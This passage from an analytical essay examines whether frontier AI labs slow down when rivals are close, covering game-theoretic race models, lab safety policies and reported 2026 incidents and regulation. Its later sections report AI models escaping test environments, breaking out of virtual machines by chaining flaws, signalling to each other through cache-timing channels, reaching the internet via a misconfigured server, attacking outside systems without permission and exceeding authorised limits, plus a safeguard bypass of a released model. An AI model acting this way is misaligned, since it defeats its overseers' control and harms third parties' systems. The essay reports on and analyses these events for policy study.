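The contest matters less if AGI is less dangerous than Gan assumes. When he lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, and removing the contest closes 69% of the gap rather than 91%. Below about 12%, the contest isn't needed to explain the race, because a month's delay would add so little safety that ordinary impatience would lead labs to put more than half their computing power into research. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. These aren't quite comparable,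 since Gan's figure assumes a full-speed takeoff, but many researchers may well put the risk below that 12% threshold.

The case for delay also assumes that safety knowledge grows with time. If it didn't, waiting would only prolong the danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

The biggest gap in Gan's model, when applied to a lab that is already ahead, is that all the labs start level. Each chooses its speed once and keeps to it for the whole takeoff. A lab that slows down in the model falls behind, whereas a lab with a six-month lead could slow down for a while and still be first. Gan also leaves out what labs earn from customers along the way. His results apply to several labs approaching AGI together, so we can't use them to predict what an established leader would do.

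### Disasters that deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that labs might keep racing even if the possible disaster were severe, because a catastrophe would hit the loser of the race as hard as the winner.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, costs 10 to deploy and has a 50% chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, everyone loses 200. A lab that deploys it can expect 50 from the prize, minus 100 for the possible catastrophe and 10 for the cost, which comes to −60. If it waits and its rival deploys the same AGI, it can expect −100. So it deploys, even though it expects to lose. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, deploying would be worth −960 and waiting −1,000. The difference would still be 40, because the lab faces the same expected catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys. Tan calls the range of cases where labs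 race towards an expected loss the "suicide region".

A lab that thinks it is more careful than its rival behaves even worse in this model. If it believes its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe, against 50% for the rival's, its advantage from going first is 70 with the smaller catastrophe and 250 with the larger one. Such a lab races harder the more it fears a catastrophe. The model formalizes the problem that every lab can think it is the careful one.

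Tan's conclusion depends on his assumption that somebody will deploy AGI at that moment whatever the lab does. If nobody else would deploy AGI, waiting would be worth 0 and deploying would still be worth −60.

A 2025 study for RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon leaves that possibility open. As Tan summarises it, two players decide before the race whether to develop AGI safely or try to get there first. They face a prisoner's dilemma if the benefit of moving first outweighs the risk from misaligned AI. If the risk outweighs the benefit, neither gains by breaking mutual restraint, so the prospect of a bad enough disaster does deter them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's two columns of scores differ in the same way. Tan replies that the real race has already begun, and that a player must now assume its rival is accelerating.

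Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms can race at an expected loss even without Tan's strict version of the argument. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Giving each firm more resources then makes the race more dangerous. Below the critical number, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, and more resources can make them safer as well as faster. A limit on chips could therefore help in a crowded industry but do harm in one with two or three firms.

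Sharing AGI's value with the runner-up would weaken the incentive that drives the race in Tan's model. In the example with the smaller catastrophe, the runner-up would have to receive about 48% of that value before a lab had no reason to deploy too early. A lab might agree to this before anyone knew who would win, but would be unlikely to afterwards.

### What a leader does when its rival can respond

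In most of the models so far, labs make one decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and only then, a catastrophe could end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means developing no faster than safety allows.

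Suppose a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and cuts its rival's by 10%, while safety advances at half that speed. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves to match safety, each firm's profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster. If one firm switches to racing and its rival's speed stays the same, that firm's profits grow 10 points faster. If the yearly risk of catastrophe from racing is below 5%, the firms won't keep to a safe pace. If it is above 10%, pacing is stable and permanent racing isn't.

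Between 5% and 10%, the firms could either both race or both pace. Both would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Labs in that position could be stuck in a race only because each expects the other to race, and a change in those expectations might end it even if the technology and the market stayed the same.

Fudenberg and Koh also allow one firm to start ahead, which Gan doesn't. When the leader slows down, the follower keeps racing until it has caught up, so the leader gives up its whole lead. If the follower then slows down too, the leader has traded its lead for a safe future, but if the follower keeps racing, the leader has gained only a short break from the danger. In one of their examples, a leader facing a rival that never stops earns about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing, so it races.

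In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader whose AI is already far beyond what safety research can handle doesn't slow down at all, because safety would take too long to catch up. This is a problem for Greenblatt and Larsen's Plan C, because by the time its AI could automate research, a firm interested only in profit might decide that stopping was no longer worthwhile. The firms in the model count a catastrophe only as lost profits, so a lab that also cared about people outside the company would be more willing to pause.

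Secret models make pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can use a new model internally for six months before rivals learn about it, the firm can speed up for that long before anyone reacts. At the 12% discount rate and 5.2% yearly risk used above, pacing works only if rivals find out within about seven months. If the yearly risk is 5.5%, pacing works as long as they find out within about seventeen months. Once the risk is high enough, the firms will pace no matter how long their models stay secret.

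Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing about rivals raises the risk, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it can lower it, because the firms in their model can use what they learn to hold each other to a safe pace. Real labs are closer to this second case, since they have repeated chances to react. But knowledge could become dangerous again near the end of the race. Tan expects a leader that is sure of its lead to put safety first, but expects a follower to deploy whatever it has if it can see that the leader is about to finish.

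### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that labs calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. It analysed the choices of 338 participants from 172 pairs, who played a game presented as a race to develop AI.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. But each Unsafe choice increased the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

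The experimenters varied only the maximum chance of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of a setback. Before collecting the data, the experimenters predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was higher, and that people who disliked risk would choose Unsafe less often. Neither prediction held. Players in the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and their attitudes to risk didn't predict what they did.

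When the experimenters looked for other explanations, the clearest was the opponent's last move. In their most detailed analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just chosen it. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead. But this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment also didn't assign players to be ahead or behind. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so a player's position partly reflects how willing they already were to take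 risks.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simple evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common. With strong selection and a low maximum risk, players who always choose Unsafe do best. When the maximum risk is 60%, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then respond to the opponent. At 90%, it is to start with Safe and then respond to the opponent. The model fits the experiment best when players' choices are very noisy, so the real participants were much less consistent than these strategies suggest.

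The experiment differs from competition between AI companies in several ways. Participants risked setbacks only to themselves, whereas a catastrophe at one lab could harm everyone. They saw what their opponent had done in every round, but labs often don't know what their rivals have done. A company also has a board, lawyers and safety staff who can object before it takes a risk, and investors who may object if it doesn't. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone. Its best-supported finding is that people take more risks when their opponent does. This probably applies to labs better than the effect of falling behind does, since labs follow each other's releases closely.

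### The assumptions that decide the answer

In all the models, labs can end up going faster than any of them would like. The models differ mainly in what happens when one lab holds back.

| Model | What follows if one lab holds back | Whether greater danger slows labs down |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | A rival deploys AI that is at least as dangerous | No, however large the disaster |
| RAND's two-player game | The rival may hold back too | Yes, once the danger outweighs the advantage of being first |
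| Gan | The danger from that lab falls, and rivals change speed a little | Yes, if the contest stays the same |
| Fudenberg and Koh | If the leader holds back, the danger falls, and the rival may stop once it has caught up | Yes, above a certain level |

Tan's assumption looks most realistic in the last weeks before two labs finish together. It is much less realistic when the runner-up is a year behind, because a pause by the leader would then delay the most dangerous AI. Knowing that its lead was secure could therefore make a lab more cautious. None of these models includes a lead that grows because the leader's AI is improving itself. If a lead did grow this way, the leader might have more time to be careful, but it would also lose more by slowing down early.

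Researchers could measure several quantities that the models now assume. The value of a month in Gan's model depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. To measure that speed, a lab could plant hidden faults in a model and record how many its safety team had found after one, three and six months. Researchers could estimate the strength of the contest from sales figures, by checking whether a lab that released the best model three months before its rivals kept many of its new customers once the rivals caught up. If it did, the reward for speed would be large. If it didn't, the prize in Gan's model would have to come from somewhere other than today's market.

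The labs' own records would be the most direct evidence of whether competition makes them less cautious. Each lab knows how many days it spent testing each AI model, how much computing power its safety team had at the time, and when it learned that a competitor was about to release something better. If a lab tested for less time whenever a rival came close, and for longer when it was well ahead, that would be much better evidence than any of these theoretical models can provide.

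## Whether labs slow down when rivals are close

Those records are private, but labs have published policies on what they would do if a rival got close to AGI or took fewer precautions. In 2026 several labs stopped part of their work for safety reasons, so we can compare what they promised with what they did.

### OpenAI's pledge to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger might be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

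This pledge goes further than plans for using a lead, because a lab that kept it would leave the race. But the wording gives OpenAI a lot of room to carry on, since OpenAI itself would judge who was ahead and whether the other project was careful enough to deserve help. Suppose it thought that Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and that its own chance was 65%. Both labs would pass the two-year test, but OpenAI could say that Anthropic wasn't going to get there first. If Anthropic had made the same pledge and also thought it was ahead, both would keep racing, which the pledge was supposed to prevent.

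OpenAI used to cite the pledge as a reason to trust the company. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the pledge, along with a cap on investors' profits, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025. The pledge was still on its website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published that April, doesn't mention it. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further.

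Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That is a natural reading, though Altman didn't say whether the principles replaced the Charter. In the same document he promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles changed.

Working with a rival for a while is a much smaller sacrifice than helping it win, and it could happen sooner because OpenAI wouldn't first have to admit that it was losing. The change also fits Altman's stated view of AGI. Euronews quotes a blog post in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that nobody should have the ring. Someone who believes that has little reason to help a single competitor get it, however careful the competitor is.

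### What OpenAI may do if a rival is less careful

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified what the safeguards must achieve.

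A model counts as Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in about four weeks, a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. The rule would therefore apply in the middle of takeoff, when OpenAI could lose the most by stopping.

OpenAI has left itself a way to relax its safeguards, though not simply because a rival is close. The rival must have developed or released a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must have rigorously confirmed this. It may then lower its own requirements if it meets three conditions:

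- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to back this up.

Suppose OpenAI's model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and an equally capable rival refuses 80%. Criminals can already use the rival's model, so OpenAI might argue that dropping to 90% would add little risk. If the rival then dropped to 60%, OpenAI could use the same argument to drop further. It would always be more careful than the rival, but its level of caution would depend on the rival's.

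The first condition should limit this, because two poorly safeguarded models can help criminals more than one. But OpenAI's leaders would decide whether the condition had been met. An internal safety group advises them, and the board can reverse their decision. The provision would also be hard to use during a secret race, since OpenAI could rarely confirm what safeguards a rival had applied to a model kept for internal use.

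### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic once committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead.

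Anthropic argues in the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It has also committed to staying in line with them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

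This distinction matters most once AI automates research. Anthropic would consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also be crossed if AI progress became twice as fast and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. (Twice as fast means two years of progress in one. If a lab's effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.)

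Anthropic's plans for that point include ambitious security projects; logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble; alignment tests; and public risk reports with an outside reviewer. The industry recommendations are stricter. Under them, a developer should be able to argue strongly that its models don't have dangerous goals, that even the best-resourced attackers couldn't use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe, and that insiders, including the chief executive, couldn't either. But Anthropic doesn't unconditionally promise to stop if it can't make that argument.

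Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a person at Anthropic who pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. The author accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of having made a binding commitment.

Anthropic's reasoning is hard to dismiss, because if the second lab is two weeks behind, a pause by the first delays the most powerful AI by only two weeks. But a lab feels the most pressure to cut its testing short when the race is that close, so Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the cases where the promise would have been most useful. On Epoch's index, Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart at the end of July 2026. If that reflected their real positions, Anthropic had no significant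 lead and so no obligation to pause.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI was the first of the two labs to publicly stop training. In July 2026, some of its models exploited a software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had removed the models' usual guardrails for the test.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its leading models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code. On 7 August it determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

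On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to doing so at the Critical level. That framework, written sixteen months earlier, seems to have had some effect. But OpenAI didn't stop everything, because some of Astra's training and evaluation already met the stricter security requirements. Many other workloads stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to safer systems.

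OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and then sold a restricted version to the public. It could say that it had put the safeguards in place before its framework strictly required them. It had done less well at updating the framework itself. In 2025 it expected to do so before any model reached Critical, but in August 2026 it was still promising a revision.

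While OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it didn't need to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Less than two weeks later, on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had also attacked outside systems without permission.

### The September pause and what came after

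OpenAI's new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model stuck on a search task found a badly configured server, used it to reach the internet, and asked a public chatbot for help. Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but the company didn't stop the run until two and a half hours later. For the most serious alerts, the procedure OpenAI had described in August required staff to pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was one of those alerts, staff paused the run about two hours late.

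This time OpenAI stopped much more of its work. It paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted eleven days, and training resumed on 1 October. Its rivals kept going, with Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon the day before OpenAI resumed training.

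Before resuming training, OpenAI looked for security weaknesses by having its own models try to reach the internet, cross internal security boundaries, or contact other models they were supposed to be isolated from. Infobae describes how the models broke out of virtual machines by combining several software flaws. Some passed information to each other by measuring how quickly they could read a processor's memory cache. In Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI says its models found vulnerabilities in almost every service it had left connected for purposes such as logging and authentication.

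In late October OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without any internet access until safety research justified restoring it. The models now train on a stored copy of web content. This makes another escape less likely, but OpenAI warned that more capable models might find weaknesses it doesn't know about. The change also doesn't explain why the model looked for a way out when it got stuck.

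OpenAI didn't go ahead with the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Two weeks before that post, OpenAI released another model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that it went to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. The model had helped OpenAI develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown.

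These two decisions can be reconciled, because OpenAI can reduce the misuse of GPT-6 Cyber by choosing its customers carefully, but that doesn't fix a model that goes beyond its instructions. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore some evidence of caution about alignment. It would be better evidence if OpenAI had also limited how its own researchers use the model, because an unreleased model can still help build the next one.

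Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta, too, had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Meta's best model was about seven months behind the leader on Epoch's index that summer, so labs that are behind sometimes accept delays too.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the whole industry to move more slowly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restates its three steps:

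1. Companies take in embedded evaluators, outside experts who get roughly the access an employee has.
2. Democratic governments and the industry work together to control the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. Altman agreed that labs should pace frontier development and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Musk replied, "Dario is right."

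METR had to ask companies about specific worries, but an embedded evaluator who can read what the staff read might find a problem that nobody outside had thought to ask about. The first step doesn't slow a lab down by itself, though, because the lab could carry on even if an evaluator reported that it was taking too much risk. So the step Anthropic committed to unilaterally was the one that would delay it least.

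Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose AI's benefits, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it ever came to believe otherwise. He does want labs to slow down enough to get through this period safely, and in November he proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

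He also argues that having close rivals can make labs more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A lab would copy its rivals' precautions, as it copies their products, because it might otherwise lose staff or customers.

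The events of the autumn fit this account only loosely. Altman matched the pledge on evaluators. According to TechCrunch, as cited by Infobae, Anthropic had tightened internet access for its most capable models about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own ban. But OpenAI had just had two escapes and would have needed better controls whatever Anthropic did. Both measures also set a lab back much less than a long delay would. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. A rival could do the same, but it would have a strong reason not to.

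He admits that his strategy of staying ahead can give a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the field. Critics think the second effect is larger. In November, just before its shares went on sale, Anthropic said that it had activated part of its scaling policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, accused the company of recklessly racing towards self-improving AI.

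### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's two training pauses show that a lab can stop some of its training for a week or two while competitors are close. The pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a quarter of the typical lead OpenAI's models had held over the nearest competitor. At the usual rate of progress, models gain about one point on Epoch's index in that time, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Greenblatt's Plan C would have a leader spend two to nine months of its lead, and nobody has yet tried anything like that.

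OpenAI may also have been further ahead than it looked. Its released models were level with Anthropic's at the end of July, but it already had Astra, a stronger model it had not released. A short pause is less risky for a company in that position than for one that has just released its best model. The August pause is therefore weaker evidence of how labs behave in a close race than the public scores suggest.

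Permanent precautions could slow a lab down more than pauses do. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Suppose running those models takes up half of a lab's research computing power, and the lab can't get more chips. It will get about a sixth less done in that half, and a twelfth less overall. Over a year, that is equivalent to losing a month, which is longer than both of OpenAI's pauses combined. If OpenAI keeps the monitoring running after press coverage ends and rivals don't copy it, that will be stronger evidence that it is willing to fall behind than a two-week pause was.

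Even a lab that made a large sacrifice would achieve only part of what it wanted. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint brings less than a third of the benefit of a rule that binds everyone.

### Do they stop only after something goes wrong?

The simplest explanation of OpenAI's pauses is that the company stops after an accident and starts again once it has fixed the cause. Both training pauses followed an escape, and neither lasted much more than two weeks. Even a company that didn't worry about AGI might do the same, because a model that can get out of its test environment can damage the company's own systems and expose it to lawsuits.

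But accidents weren't the only reason OpenAI slowed down. Its tests of Astra also contributed to the August pause, and it told Fortune that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests and still hadn't released it by mid-November, a much longer delay than either pause. These are the best examples so far of a lab acting on a warning before any harm was done.

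The accidents may still have made those decisions easier. By September, the public and the press were watching for another escape, and OpenAI had more to lose from one than in the spring. It might have released the same model in a quieter year. Every major decision in those few months came soon after an incident, so nobody can rule that out.

Whether a lab stops also depends on the kind of problem it finds. Engineers can fix a security hole in a network in days and then test the fix. Finding out whether a model has hidden aims could take months, and the lab might never be sure of the answer. A lab that reliably stops to fix security holes might not stop to investigate hidden aims, especially if its next model was already ready.

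### Evidence that would settle it

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra could show whether it slows down when rivals are close. If it releases the model after it passes the tests it failed in September, regardless of what competitors have done, the company will have shown that it can wait. If it lowers its requirements because a rival has released something equally dangerous, under its own framework it must say so and show that its safeguards are still stronger. If it releases the model soon after a rival's release, with no such announcement and no new test results, it would look much more like a lab protecting its position.

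OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It could publish the dates of these reviews and how long each one delayed a model. Suppose it held twelve reviews in a year, six when a rival was within a month of catching up and six when the nearest rival was at least three months behind. If delays averaged five days when the rival was close and 30 days otherwise, competition was probably shortening them, whereas an average of 30 days in both groups would mean it probably wasn't making much difference. Twelve cases would be too few to prove either, but several labs could pool their figures.

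Such figures would still leave out pauses that were requested but refused or cut short. If a safety team asked for two months and the chief executive gave it a week, the public would hear about the one-week pause at most. Embedded evaluators could record what the team asked for, what the leaders decided, and what everyone involved knew about the competition at the time.

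## What governments could do to a lab that is ahead

A lab could be years ahead of its rivals and still have to obey a court order. A government could inspect the lab, slow its work or take control of it. It could also pass rules that protect the lab from competitors, intentionally or not. Most of the powers governments have over AI labs today take effect when a company releases a model, so they work less well on a lab that keeps its best model for its own research.

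### Seeing inside

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that cover how AI developers use their own models internally. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally escapes their oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

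SB 53 covers a model even if it never goes on sale. But the lab does the risk assessment and writes the summary, and the law gives California no power to make the lab stop using the model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in every six and a half minutes at its October 2026 revenue rate.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An early version would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Legislators later moved the act much closer to California's law. It now requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it should cover internal models mainly through what the lab chooses to write about them.

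Illinois' SB 315 requires audits from 2028, which could end the reliance on a lab's own account. Auditors could miss an unreleased model that is more powerful than anything on sale unless they also examine internal models, as they would have to do to check whether a lab follows its whole safety plan. The audits may also come late, since OpenAI wants its automated researcher by March 2028.

The federal government has no comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order letting companies voluntarily give the government their most powerful models to test up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order creates no licence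 or approval requirement. If a lab never released its model, there would be no release date from which to count the 30 days.

### Holding a lab back

The European Commission has stronger powers on paper. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company earning revenue at Anthropic's October rate, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion.

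These rules generally apply to models that a company puts on the European market. A lab that used a model only for its own research would mostly fall outside them, and a lab with no European customers would lose nothing if the Commission ordered it to withdraw. The Commission has the most power over companies that sell a lot in Europe, and a lab that hoarded its model would sell little there.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers models before release. Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, and the companies agreed to four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the first as monitoring models during training and deployment, partly to prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside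 auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee reviews the results.

But the accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Gan adds that companies needn't publish the audit results. The accord also sets no limit on the speed of progress, so a lab could pass every audit while its models improved ten times as fast as its rivals'.

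The signatories promised on 3 December to hire an outside auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

The government is also still deciding what it wants. In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February. The task force has asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in three areas, including the control and accountability of models.

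The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to hand over evidence. In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an investigation it had opened that summer. Curi (2026) first reported the subpoenas in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and a spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and plans to seek testimony from top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Around mid-October, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under consumer protection law.

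An investigation like this can uncover facts about internal models, because the incidents that prompted it happened during the labs' own tests. But the FTC has to show that a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. If a lab told customers that it had stopped using a dangerous model and secretly kept using it, the FTC might have a case. If the lab had made no such claim and was just pulling ahead, it would be much harder to show that it had wronged consumers.

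### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

The US government has already forced a leading lab to withdraw its best models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were.

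Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that the shutdown took only hours. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order applied even inside Anthropic's own offices because export law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology in the United States as an export.

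The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique led to routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 showed how to exploit a flaw, every other model Anthropic tested could too.

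Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the administration in justifying an order that disrupted a product with, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's account is more detailed than the administration's and easier to test, since anyone with the Amazon report could try the same prompts on other models. The company also says that experts at the Commerce Department's AI centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department suspended a model whose original safeguards its own experts rated highly.

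Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, connects the restrictions to the Pentagon's earlier decision to flag Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The order of events alone doesn't show that this decision led to the restrictions, and the government and Anthropic both cite the bypass as the reason for them.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models and a large amount of computing power for government testing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out.

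*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that before the controls on Anthropic ended, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI did so, and may have been more willing to comply because its competitor's best product had just become unavailable.

This shows that the US government can take a model off the market in an afternoon. It is much weaker evidence that the government could stop a lab from using a model in secret. Officials heard about the problem because Amazon had access to Fable 5 and tested it, which it could not have done if Anthropic had kept the model to itself.

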